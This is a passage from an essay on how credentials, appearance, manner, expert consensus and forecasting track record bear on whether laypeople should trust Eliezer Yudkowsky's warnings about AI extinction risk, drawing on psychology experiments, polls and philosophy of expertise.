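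If the same is true of AI, critics of Yudkowsky's schooling have picked one of the weaker attacks. The complaint that he struggles with the basics of deep learning is closest to the last row of the table and may not be much more effective. The commenter on The Motte who called his warnings a grift made a more damaging charge, with less evidence. Piper's remark that AI executives are getting rich while risking other people's lives is also the kind of attack that works. Fradera (2018), in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques*, points out that a conflict of interest is fairly easy to allege or imply. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites carry the claim that medical research is full of such conflicts.

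These results may not fully apply to Yudkowsky. Every scientist in the experiment was called "Dr.", even those with a poor degree, whereas Yudkowsky has no degree. Few people care about foot powder, but many already have feelings about AI. The scientists also gave no reasons for their claims, so participants had little to judge except the person, while Yudkowsky has written a book setting out his reasons.

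The experiment also had no version in which a claim appeared without a scientist's name, so it can't show whether an attack made people doubt the claim itself or only removed the credibility that the scientist's name had added. In the worked example about credentials, an attack would push a listener below 10% in the first case and back to 10% in the second.

The results also don't prove that attacks on training have no effect. With 439 students, the margin of error on the figure of −0.07 is about 0.12 points either way, so the true effect could be nearly a third as large as that of a flawed study. The students' reaction to the charge of sloppiness would have passed the usual test of significance on its own, and failed only the stricter test that the researchers applied because they were making six comparisons. In a blog post about the work, *Ad hominem attacks on scientists*, Barnes, Johnston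 and colleagues said they would like to see others find the same effect with different materials and methods.

### No academic background

The closest test of how a missing degree affects audiences comes from Germany. In *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave everyone the same short text, which claimed that nature-based measures alone are enough to prevent natural disasters, but varied the description of its author.

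In the first of three experiments, 203 people from a university mailing list read a text attributed either to an academic with a long career who had advised on the subject internationally, or to an amateur with no academic background who had become interested after a flood in their home town. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the text's credibility at 4.85 when they thought the academic had written it and 4.47 when they thought the amateur had. Their ratings of the author's expertise differed much more, at 5.97 for the academic and 3.51 for the amateur.

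The second experiment used 182 people from a crowdsourcing site, who were older on average and had more varied schooling. This time the author's background made no significant difference. In the third, with 206 people, the researchers tested academic expertise and personal experience separately. A doctorate and an academic career raised the text's credibility by about half a point, but living through a major flood and then working on flood prevention did not raise it.

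Ulsperger and colleagues think the second experiment failed mainly because its author descriptions mixed the two kinds of expertise. They may be right, but a small effect can also fail to appear by chance in a sample of about 200. They conclude that academic credentials give a "decisive advantage", which is too strong a claim for a half-point effect that appeared in two of three experiments.

Yudkowsky probably loses some credibility with strangers because he has no degree. In the third experiment, practical experience did nothing to make up for missing credentials, which is discouraging for autodidacts in general. But a flood survivor is not a close match for Yudkowsky, who has chapters in Oxford and Cambridge volumes, and the experiment did not include a self-taught author with academic publications.

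All three experiments varied only the introduction to the author, and none tested an attack made afterwards. Someone who listens to Yudkowsky for an hour and then learns that he left school after eighth grade might disregard it because they have already formed a view of him. They might also feel they should have been told sooner, and react more strongly than the German readers did.

### Faces, white coats and goggles

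Research on appearance has mostly dealt with faces. In *A thin slice of science communication*, Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark describe experiments they published in 2017 using photographs of real scientists. People were more interested in the work of scientists who looked competent, moral and attractive. Those who looked competent and moral also seemed more like good scientists, but those who looked attractive or sociable seemed less like good scientists.

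The researchers then paired scientists' faces with real science news stories. The faces influenced which stories people chose, especially when they expected to watch a video rather than read an article. People also thought the research was better when a competent-looking scientist had supposedly done it. That effect was quite small, even though they had compared some of the most competent-looking faces with some of the least. In a University of Cambridge press release, Skylark said it was not yet clear how much this affected the spread and acceptance of scientific ideas among the public.

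The later study used 100 science talks from TED's website, each 5 to 14 minutes long. Seventy-three students watched silent 30-second clips, one from each talk, and rated how competent, moral, sociable or attractive the speakers looked. Another 300 people each watched five of the talks in full, with sound, and rated the research and the presentation.

Impressions from the silent clips barely predicted how good viewers thought the research was. The correlation with how competent the speaker looked was −0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For attractiveness it was 0.15, which could easily be chance. A sample of 100 talks could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.28 or more, so small effects may still exist. The researchers' preferred explanation is that viewers learn so much about a speaker from a full talk that it outweighs what they could see in a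 silent clip.

This result is encouraging for Yudkowsky's TED talk, whose eleven-minute length would have fitted the study. It is less reassuring for videos elsewhere online, because the study's viewers sat in cubicles with headphones and were paid to watch, while somebody scrolling through YouTube can skip a video if they dislike how the speaker looks in the thumbnail. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that looks matter more for whether people start watching than for what they think afterwards. A golden hat could attract viewers or put them off, since it draws attention as well as ridicule. TED speakers also tend to dress fairly normally, so the study provides little evidence about speakers in steampunk goggles.

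Most research on experts' clothes concerns doctors and teachers, and it supports the people who want Yudkowsky to dress up. *The impact of how physicians self‐present* reports that people thought male doctors warmer and more competent in formal clothes than in informal ones, even if they had little trust in doctors generally. *Do a pedagogical agent’s clothing and an animated video’s setting affect learning?* reviews earlier work, in which patients most trusted doctors in white coats and audiences preferred presentations by formally dressed students. Formally dressed teachers seemed knowledgeable and organised, but less approachable.

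One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that goggles were fine for an unimportant online debate, though not for meeting the president. *Factors Affecting Physicians’ Credibility on Twitter When Sharing Health Information* describes an experiment that provides some evidence against this. People preferred a doctor's online profile when the picture showed a white coat and stethoscope instead of casual clothes, and this was as true on Facebook as on the more formal medical site WebMD.

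But a white coat shows patients that the wearer belongs to a profession, and AI researchers have no such uniform. A suit might make Yudkowsky look more like a lobbyist than a scientist. These studies also compared formal clothes with casual ones, not with costumes.

Informality doesn't always damage an expert's image. In *Using selfies to challenge public stereotypes of scientists*, Jarreau, Cancellare and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on how 1,620 people saw scientists on Instagram. Scientists who posted selfies from the laboratory or the field seemed warmer and more trustworthy than those who posted pictures of only their work, and no less competent. The selfies still showed them at work, however, so the result may not apply to clothing unrelated to the work, such as a steampunk outfit.

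There is less evidence about the effect of a speaker's manner. *They never appear on TV* reports a survey in which South Africans who trusted scientists more also tended to see prominent scientists as charismatic (a correlation of 0.39) and articulate (0.38). The correlation between trust and seeing them as having a good scientific reputation was slightly higher, at 0.46. Trust could be the cause rather than the effect, because people who already like scientists may be more easily charmed by them. Manner probably still makes some difference, though. The listener who called the EconTalk interview a train wreck complained about Yudkowsky's answers and didn't mention his clothes.

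### Whom people trust about AI

Polls give a rough idea of which messengers audiences already tend to trust. In May 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. According to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), independent scientists came first, with 54% trusting them a lot or some, compared with 47% for the general public, 41% for state governments and 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all.

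Other surveys have had similar results. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center on 4 December, reports that few people expect those leaders to act in the public's interest. *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026), also from Pew, reports that most Americans do expect this of scientists, though fewer than before the pandemic. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults found that AI itself is not a polarised issue, but that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party.

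Whether Yudkowsky benefits from this depends on whether people think of him as a scientist. In the most useful poll on that point, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. The poll was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. University researchers, international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits all scored well, and Yudkowsky fairly fits the last group. Gyges's description of him as "a fan fiction author" is also accurate, but it doesn't place him in any of those groups. Labels may do damage by changing what sort of person the audience thinks it is hearing from, though the poll did not test this.

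One person in five told Bryson Gillette that they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So the most worried listeners are also among the hardest for any messenger to reach, including Yudkowsky. People who knew little about what AI can do were unusual in trusting company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and non-profits.

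These polls are about types of people in general, and someone who says they trust scientists may still ignore the next one they hear. Experiments are better evidence, but few have varied who delivers a message about AI. In one online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, people's opinions depended on whether the message was positive or negative, but very little on whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it.

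*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on AI risk itself, run in China in April 2026. Each of 635 adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about a danger from AI. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, their fear of AI and their trust in AI, but the published description of the data does not give the results. The six sources did not include activists or former insiders, such as Yudkowsky and Coxon.

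*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is more directly about doom, although its participants were AI experts, not members of the public. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. One was by Stuart Russell, whose textbook discusses Yudkowsky's ideas. Two were well-known warnings by Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. Because the texts differed as well as their authors, a stronger reaction to Russell could be due to his reputation or to what he wrote.

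The Floridian who wanted Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public had suggested Soares as his replacement. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard on Yudkowsky's own book. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people surveyed both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

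The argument had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Newcomers are also the least able to check the argument and the most likely to rely on their impression of the speaker.

But the survey can't show how much of the change was due to Soares. Nobody else gave the same talk, and Yudkowsky might have done better or worse with the same audience. The attendees had also chosen to come to an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour on the subject.

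Even a better messenger may not persuade the public. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and industry leaders, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics could not dismiss these signatories for lacking degrees. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that this and similar warnings from authority figures made the public more interested in regulating AI. It argues that campaigners should not lead with extinction. If that is right, Yudkowsky's message puts off more people than the way he dresses. But the paper came out before Sanders proposed his ban, and public interest may have changed since.

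### How to test it on Yudkowsky

None of this research tests Yudkowsky's own presentation, and the Reddit poll on whether to take him seriously didn't vary anything about him. A good experiment would keep his words the same and change one thing at a time.

An experimenter could film an actor giving the same ten-minute argument for AI doom twice, once in a plain jacket and once in a golden hat, with the same script and delivery. Before the video, some viewers would read that the speaker has a doctorate, some that he is a self-taught researcher with academic publications, and some that he never went to high school. Others would read nothing about him. An actor is better than Yudkowsky because some viewers would recognise Yudkowsky and already have opinions about him.

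Afterwards, some viewers would read a critic's comment, which could mock the hat, mention the missing degree or accuse the speaker of doing it for money. Others should read one that attacks the reasoning, perhaps with Konstantinou's point that wanting to cross the street doesn't make anyone conquer the city. The second comment is needed to tell whether personal attacks do more or less harm than a real objection, which was the most useful comparison in Barnes and colleagues' work.

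The questions should measure opinions of the speaker separately from opinions of AI. The German readers had a much lower opinion of the amateur than of his text, and viewers might likewise find a man in a golden hat ridiculous without changing their estimate of the danger. Viewers should also be free to stop watching, since the hat may have most of its effect, good or bad, in the first few seconds.

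Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The students' reaction to a poor degree in the foot powder experiment was only half that size, and detecting a difference that small between two separate groups would take more than 6,000 people in each.

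## How can someone who cannot judge the arguments decide whom to trust?

Most people who hear Yudkowsky can't check what he says about training and goals, and they will eventually hear someone with a doctorate call people like him scaremongers. The philosopher John Hardwig thought that laypeople who rely on experts must do so blindly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that they can often do better. He imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You could reasonably believe the descriptions until you opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold. You would then be right to stop believing him, even if you had learned nothing new about the traffic.

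Judging the speaker is therefore legitimate when you are relying on his word, provided you look for facts that work like the blindfold. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments on each side, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' appraisals of the speaker (including credentials), the speaker's interests and biases, and the speaker's track record. He suspects that track records are the best evidence when they are available. They are hard to get when the main prediction concerns machines that do not exist yet.

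Goldman also distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert knows a large body of truths about a subject and can use them to answer new questions. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence, the arguments and leading people's views of them, but may still be wrong. Yudkowsky has argued about superintelligence for more than two decades, so he has a good claim to be an expert on it in the weak sense. Whether he is also an expert in the strong sense depends largely on whether he is right, which is what the listener is trying to find out.

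### Following a debate without following the argument

Most people can't judge whether gradient descent gives developers fine control over an AI's goals, but they can see whether Yudkowsky replied to someone who said it did. Goldman thinks that if one speaker offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence and the other offers none, a novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even without being able to assess any of the rebuttals.

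He is much warier of speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the courts. AI companies can also afford media training. Yudkowsky can seem less informed than he is, and someone who took his poor performance on EconTalk for ignorance would be making the same mistake as a juror who was won over by a coached witness's manner.

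Yudkowsky's answers to objections are better evidence of whether to trust him than his fluency is, and they are uneven. He wrote a full essay in reply to François Chollet, but when Quintin Pope published a long rebuttal of his Bankless interview, he asked Pope to pick out the strongest part.

A novice can also mistake a reply that sounds like an answer for a good answer. A listener who can't judge Barnett and colleagues' objection about evolution, or the reply to it, may call the exchange a draw when a specialist might think that one side had plainly won.

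### How much agreement is worth

A view held by many experts does not always deserve more trust than a view held by one. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give you no more reason to believe the guru than he gave you himself.

Goldman proves this with Bayes's rule. Suppose X believes a claim, and you then learn that Y believes it too. Y's agreement should multiply your odds by this ratio:

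P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is false)

If Y copies everything X believes, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and your odds don't change. The same is true if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions but is as likely to adopt the mistaken ones as the correct ones. Y's agreement helps only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

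How much a second opinion adds depends on how independent it is. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, one expert's word moved a listener from 10% to 31%. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view independently raises that to 64%. Someone who just copies the first expert leaves it at 31%. Someone who agrees with the first expert 90% of the time when that expert is right, and 60% of the time when that expert is wrong, raises it to 40%.

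Many people who agree with Yudkowsky first heard the argument from him, so their agreement may not be independent evidence that he is right. It can still count if they assessed the argument themselves. Goldman allows that a person may hear X's reasons, look for flaws that X missed and agree only after dealing with them. Piper accepts only about half of Yudkowsky's book, so her agreement with that half is some evidence for it. Agreement from an admirer who has never disagreed with him about anything important adds very little.

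His critics can also copy one another. A columnist who calls AI doom a fringe idea because other columnists do adds nothing to their case.

An odd recent example is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a question about human extinction. Developers train these models on overlapping text, which probably includes both Yudkowsky's essays and his critics' estimates. The answers may be a fair summary of what people have written, but they are much weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be.

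Goldman concludes that a small group of careful, independent people can outweigh a large group of followers, but not that numbers never matter. Even if creationists with scientific training outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he writes, he would not advise a novice to side with the creationists.

### Credentials and motives

Goldman regards a degree as a kind of agreement among experts. Examiners award it when they think the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. A degree is therefore useful evidence when the examiners know their subject, but a misguided profession can also award degrees. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes, who thought the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

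Yudkowsky has weak credentials, but experts have discussed his proposals in a textbook and published his chapters. A listener who counts only degrees ignores this evidence of how experts regard his work. The evidence favours his ideas about designing safe AI, but it doesn't show that he understands deep learning, where his critics think he is weakest.

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may not have lied, since a financial interest can also bias an honest person's judgement.

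Yudkowsky has interests at stake too. His institute needs donors, he has a book to sell, and it would be painful for him to discover that his life's work was a mistake.

Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then a second opinion from the same field doesn't help. AI safety researchers might lose their funding if everyone thought the danger was small, and researchers at AI companies might lose their projects if everyone thought it was large. So it helps to notice when people say something that could hurt their own interests.

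In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. Their statement doesn't mention extinction. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. None of them had to rely on Yudkowsky to learn what their own models can do, and a slowdown would probably hurt their careers, though a cynic could answer that calling a company's products dangerously powerful also flatters the company.

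### What a layperson can look up

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about laypeople than Goldman is. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that citizens can judge scientific testimony by checking whether the people giving it are expert, honest and responsible, and then whether trustworthy experts agree. She says anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can do this easily.

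She proposes a ladder for judging expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a first degree in science and then scientists with doctorates outside the relevant field. Above them are scientists trained in the field, those who publish in it regularly and those whose work others build on. The field's leaders, who may have won major prizes or opened up an important new line of research, are at the top.

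Yudkowsky is hard to place on Anderson's ladder because it works for people who climb it in the usual order, and he did not. His schooling puts him on the lowest rung. But his publisher calls him a founding researcher of AI alignment, and if that is fair, he also meets one of the descriptions of the highest rung.

To judge whether someone is honest, Anderson tells people to look for conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Yudkowsky's critics mostly accuse him of overconfidence and ignorance rather than dishonesty.

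Anderson's test of responsibility is whether a person answers objections, submits work to peer review and lets others check it. She illustrates it with a man who denies evolution and says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to the whale. The man repeats that there are no such fossils, and a viewer who knows nothing about whales can see that he has not answered the objection.

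Yudkowsky does better than this man because he usually gives a reason when he rejects an objection. He does worse on peer review, but he spent years posting versions of his argument online, where anybody could criticize them.

Anderson's example was climate change, where a layperson can find a strong scientific consensus and official bodies that describe it. Expert opinion on AI doom is harder for a layperson to interpret. Someone who searches for it may find Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), on an anonymous website that takes its figure second-hand from coverage in Nature. They may also find Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the most advanced AI development. A high-school graduate can find both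 headlines quickly but will need longer to work out whether they conflict, because a researcher might want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a scientific consensus once it exists and to suspend judgement until then. The closest thing to a consensus on AI doom is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that Hinton, Bengio and others signed in 2023, but it doesn't estimate how large the risk is. There is no consensus on that question, so by Anderson's rule a layperson should suspend judgement on it, which does not mean treating the risk as zero.

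### What AI researchers think

The best evidence of how large a risk researchers see is a survey from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, appeared in a journal two years after the survey.

They asked a random 1,321 of these researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, so at least half of them gave 5% or more. The mean, which Kestin and Soares report, was 16.2% because some people gave much higher numbers. Both figures cover extinction as well as futures in which humans survive but lose control for good.

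Other researchers got slightly different questions, and depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of all the respondents, 68% thought that AI able to outperform humans at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that a survey of 2,778 AI researchers might have been biased towards alarm. A reader commenting on Grace's summary of the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that only 15% of the people contacted had taken part, and that researchers who were not worried might never have opened it.

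In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in disgust at the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median estimate of 5%.

That last fact is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the result. But if people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as everyone else, the 5% may owe little to expertise, since a researcher can train image classifiers for ten years without having to think about extinction.

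Grace once worked for Yudkowsky, and a suspicious reader can reasonably take that into account. It matters less than it would for an unsupported opinion, because she has published the survey's methods and anyone can check them for bias.

The 5% is a rough figure, because survey answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, which means nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that too many respondents are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents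 are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

The survey is three years old, which is a long time in AI. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but had not released the results by the end of October 2025. The study of 241 AI models still used the 2023 figures as its benchmark in November 2026.

Newer surveys cover different questions, so their results can't be compared directly with the 5% figure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI and judged that, with business as usual, 18 of them each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is as much as a severe hurricane can cost.

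Some individual researchers have recently given much higher estimates of the chance of extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several that followed Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

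Insiders who have publicly estimated the risk know current models well, so a listener should take them seriously. They also chose to speak, and nobody recorded the estimates of colleagues who kept quiet. Their estimates show that some insiders are very worried, but not what a typical insider thinks.

All this makes AI doom worth hearing about even for someone who doesn't trust Yudkowsky, but it does not support his near-certainty. Part of the gap between his estimate and the researchers' 5% median exists because he and Soares assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, while the researchers also allowed for the chance that nobody does. But one of the survey's questions did assume AI that can outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents to that question gave at least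 a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction, so 62% gave less. It also quotes Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Even someone who defers to Williams, the most frightened of these people, would put the risk well below 99.5%.

### Which degree would be the right one?

In a LessWrong argument about whose opinion of AI risk counts, one commenter said people should listen to those with relevant industry experience or academic qualifications. Another replied that Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell both have impeccable credentials, and that if either is right about the risk, the other is badly wrong.

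This shows that a listener can't settle the matter by checking who has a doctorate, but not that people without doctorates are equally likely to be right. The first commenter correctly replied that disagreement between experts is no evidence that non-experts know better.

The person who had mentioned LeCun and Russell added that someone could spend six years earning a doctorate in machine learning without once thinking about machines with general intelligence. The argument for AI doom draws on more subjects than any one degree covers. Machine learning bears on what training does to a network, decision theory on how an agent with a given goal would act, and evolutionary biology on whether the comparison with human appetites holds. Whether people could contain a hostile AI is partly a matter of computer security, and whether a treaty could stop anyone from building one is a matter of international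 relations.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. He thinks we should doubt that they are reliable there. His examples include the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. According to a passage by Ballantyne quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, researchers ran studies and concluded that the treatments did not work as advertised, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. His Nobel Prizes probably made it easier for him to mislead people.

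Nearly everyone who argues about AI doom makes some claims outside their expertise. A pioneer of neural networks who predicts what a superintelligence would want is speaking outside the field that earned him his reputation. Yudkowsky's expertise, if he has any, is in the theory of how ideal agents make decisions, the subject of his papers on cooperating programs and corrigibility. He is less qualified to describe what gradient descent does in practice, and least qualified to recommend airstrikes on data centres. A listener could reasonably trust him on decision theory, look for a second opinion on gradient descent and ask a specialist in international security about the airstrikes.

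Some of Yudkowsky's defenders go further and say that nobody has relevant experience of a superintelligence because nobody has built one. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't help him. As the LessWrong commenter who favoured qualifications pointed out, if the step from today's AI to general intelligence is so large that existing experience is useless, then Yudkowsky has no relevant experience either.

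### Should listeners filter by credentials?

Nobody has time to study every prediction of disaster, and most people without credentials who make one are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people without credentials each warn of a different catastrophe and two are right, while 50 people with credentials do the same and five are right. If each warning takes an hour to assess, someone who listens only to the people with credentials will find a real danger for every ten hours of work, compared with one for every 500 hours spent on the rest.

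The same LessWrong commenter defended the filter by arguing that an unqualified person may be right but is unlikely to be, and that hardly anyone would let such a person take charge of their health or legal affairs. The commenter added that working out from scratch whether someone reasons well is much harder than reading a CV. Courts rely on similar checks. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often tell from an expert witness's credentials and track record when the witness is testifying outside their expertise. It also argues that witnesses who do this are still at fault even if they say they are not speaking as experts.

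But the filter in this example misses two of the seven real catastrophes, and missing the end of the world would be much worse than wasting 500 hours. A sensible listener would also do a quick check of whether anyone with credentials has looked at the outsider's claim and thought it deserved an answer. Several people have in Yudkowsky's case, so the listener should no longer treat him as a random member of the thousand.

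The best objection to filtering people by credentials is that someone has to work on a subject before anyone can award degrees in it. When Yudkowsky began writing about how to make a superintelligence safe, no university taught it. A public that insisted on degrees would hear about every new danger late, and first from people trained in something else.

A crank can also excuse his lack of credentials by declaring that his subject is new. One test is whether established researchers later take the subject up. They did with alignment, which vindicates Yudkowsky's choice of subject, though not his conclusions. Their arrival also weakens the excuse for outsiders who enter the field today.

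Mizrahi makes a more sweeping objection in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. He cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that experts suffer from much the same biases. If this holds for forecasts about AI, neither a doctorate nor Yudkowsky's decades of thinking about the subject is a good reason to believe a forecast, and a listener should distrust numbers stated confidently by either side. The objection is weaker where experts regularly find out whether they were right, as doctors do when they see whether a patient recovers.

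LessWrong users also often say that people on their forum, many with no medical training, gave sound advice about masks and ventilation early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before public health agencies did. They may be right, but they are choosing a success, and plenty of other amateurs gave terrible advice in the same months. A fair comparison between amateurs and the agencies would have to count the bad advice as well.

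Filtering by credentials matters less for AI doom than it did in 2005, because researchers with doctorates now warn of extinction too. Someone who listens only to professors can hear the warning from Hinton or Bengio, but would miss Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking disaster almost certain. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates support that part of his case least.

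## Does his record of predictions tell more than his credentials?

Goldman suspected that a track record is the best evidence a novice can have about an expert, and Yudkowsky has been making predictions about technology since he was a teenager. Those predictions show more about how his reasoning about the future has worked out than a degree would, since a degree would show only that examiners once approved of him. Anyone can check some of the predictions against the dates he gave.

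The best-known attempt to judge Yudkowsky by his record of predictions is *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. He was responding to the "death with dignity" announcement, which he thought had frightened people because of who wrote it, since it contained hardly any new arguments. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He did not want people to ignore Yudkowsky's arguments, and he said that some critics make too much of the missing credentials. He put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

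Garfinkel listed six examples and openly called them cherry-picked. He said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

### Two clear failures

In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it deliberately and that it could destroy the planet, so he hoped superintelligence would come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

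In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also planned a programming language called Flare, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language realistically could. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, commented under Garfinkel's post that the idea had seemed ludicrous even then and that almost no work went into it.

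### The disputed examples

Garfinkel's other examples are more recent, and people still argue about whether they are failures at all.

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with little computing power would find some deep insight and write an AI that could reprogram itself, and the AI would take over the world shortly afterwards. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. AI companies have since needed enormous amounts of both, so Garfinkel counts this prediction against Yudkowsky.

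He overstates it in one place, though. In his main text, he writes that Yudkowsky suggested the economy could grow by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 billion billion, in little more than a week. His own footnote shows that Hanson brought up the figure and that Yudkowsky replied it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's forecast was still extreme, but it began with some number of years of slower progress.

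Another example is Yudkowsky's estimate in the early 2010s that the chance of doom was around 50%. His published case then relied on AI improving very suddenly, which many researchers have since found less convincing. Garfinkel argues that the case had too many gaps to justify so high a number, whether or not the number was right. Oliver Habryka replied in a comment that the speed hardly matters within the range most researchers consider, because people would probably be doomed whether AI overtook them in a week or in a year.

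One example concerns coherence arguments. Suppose somebody pays a dollar to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, another to swap strawberry for chocolate, and a third to swap chocolate for vanilla. They end up with the ice cream they started with and three dollars less. A capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, and theorems show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as though it were maximising a single score. Yudkowsky put this idea at the start of a 2016 introduction to AI risk.

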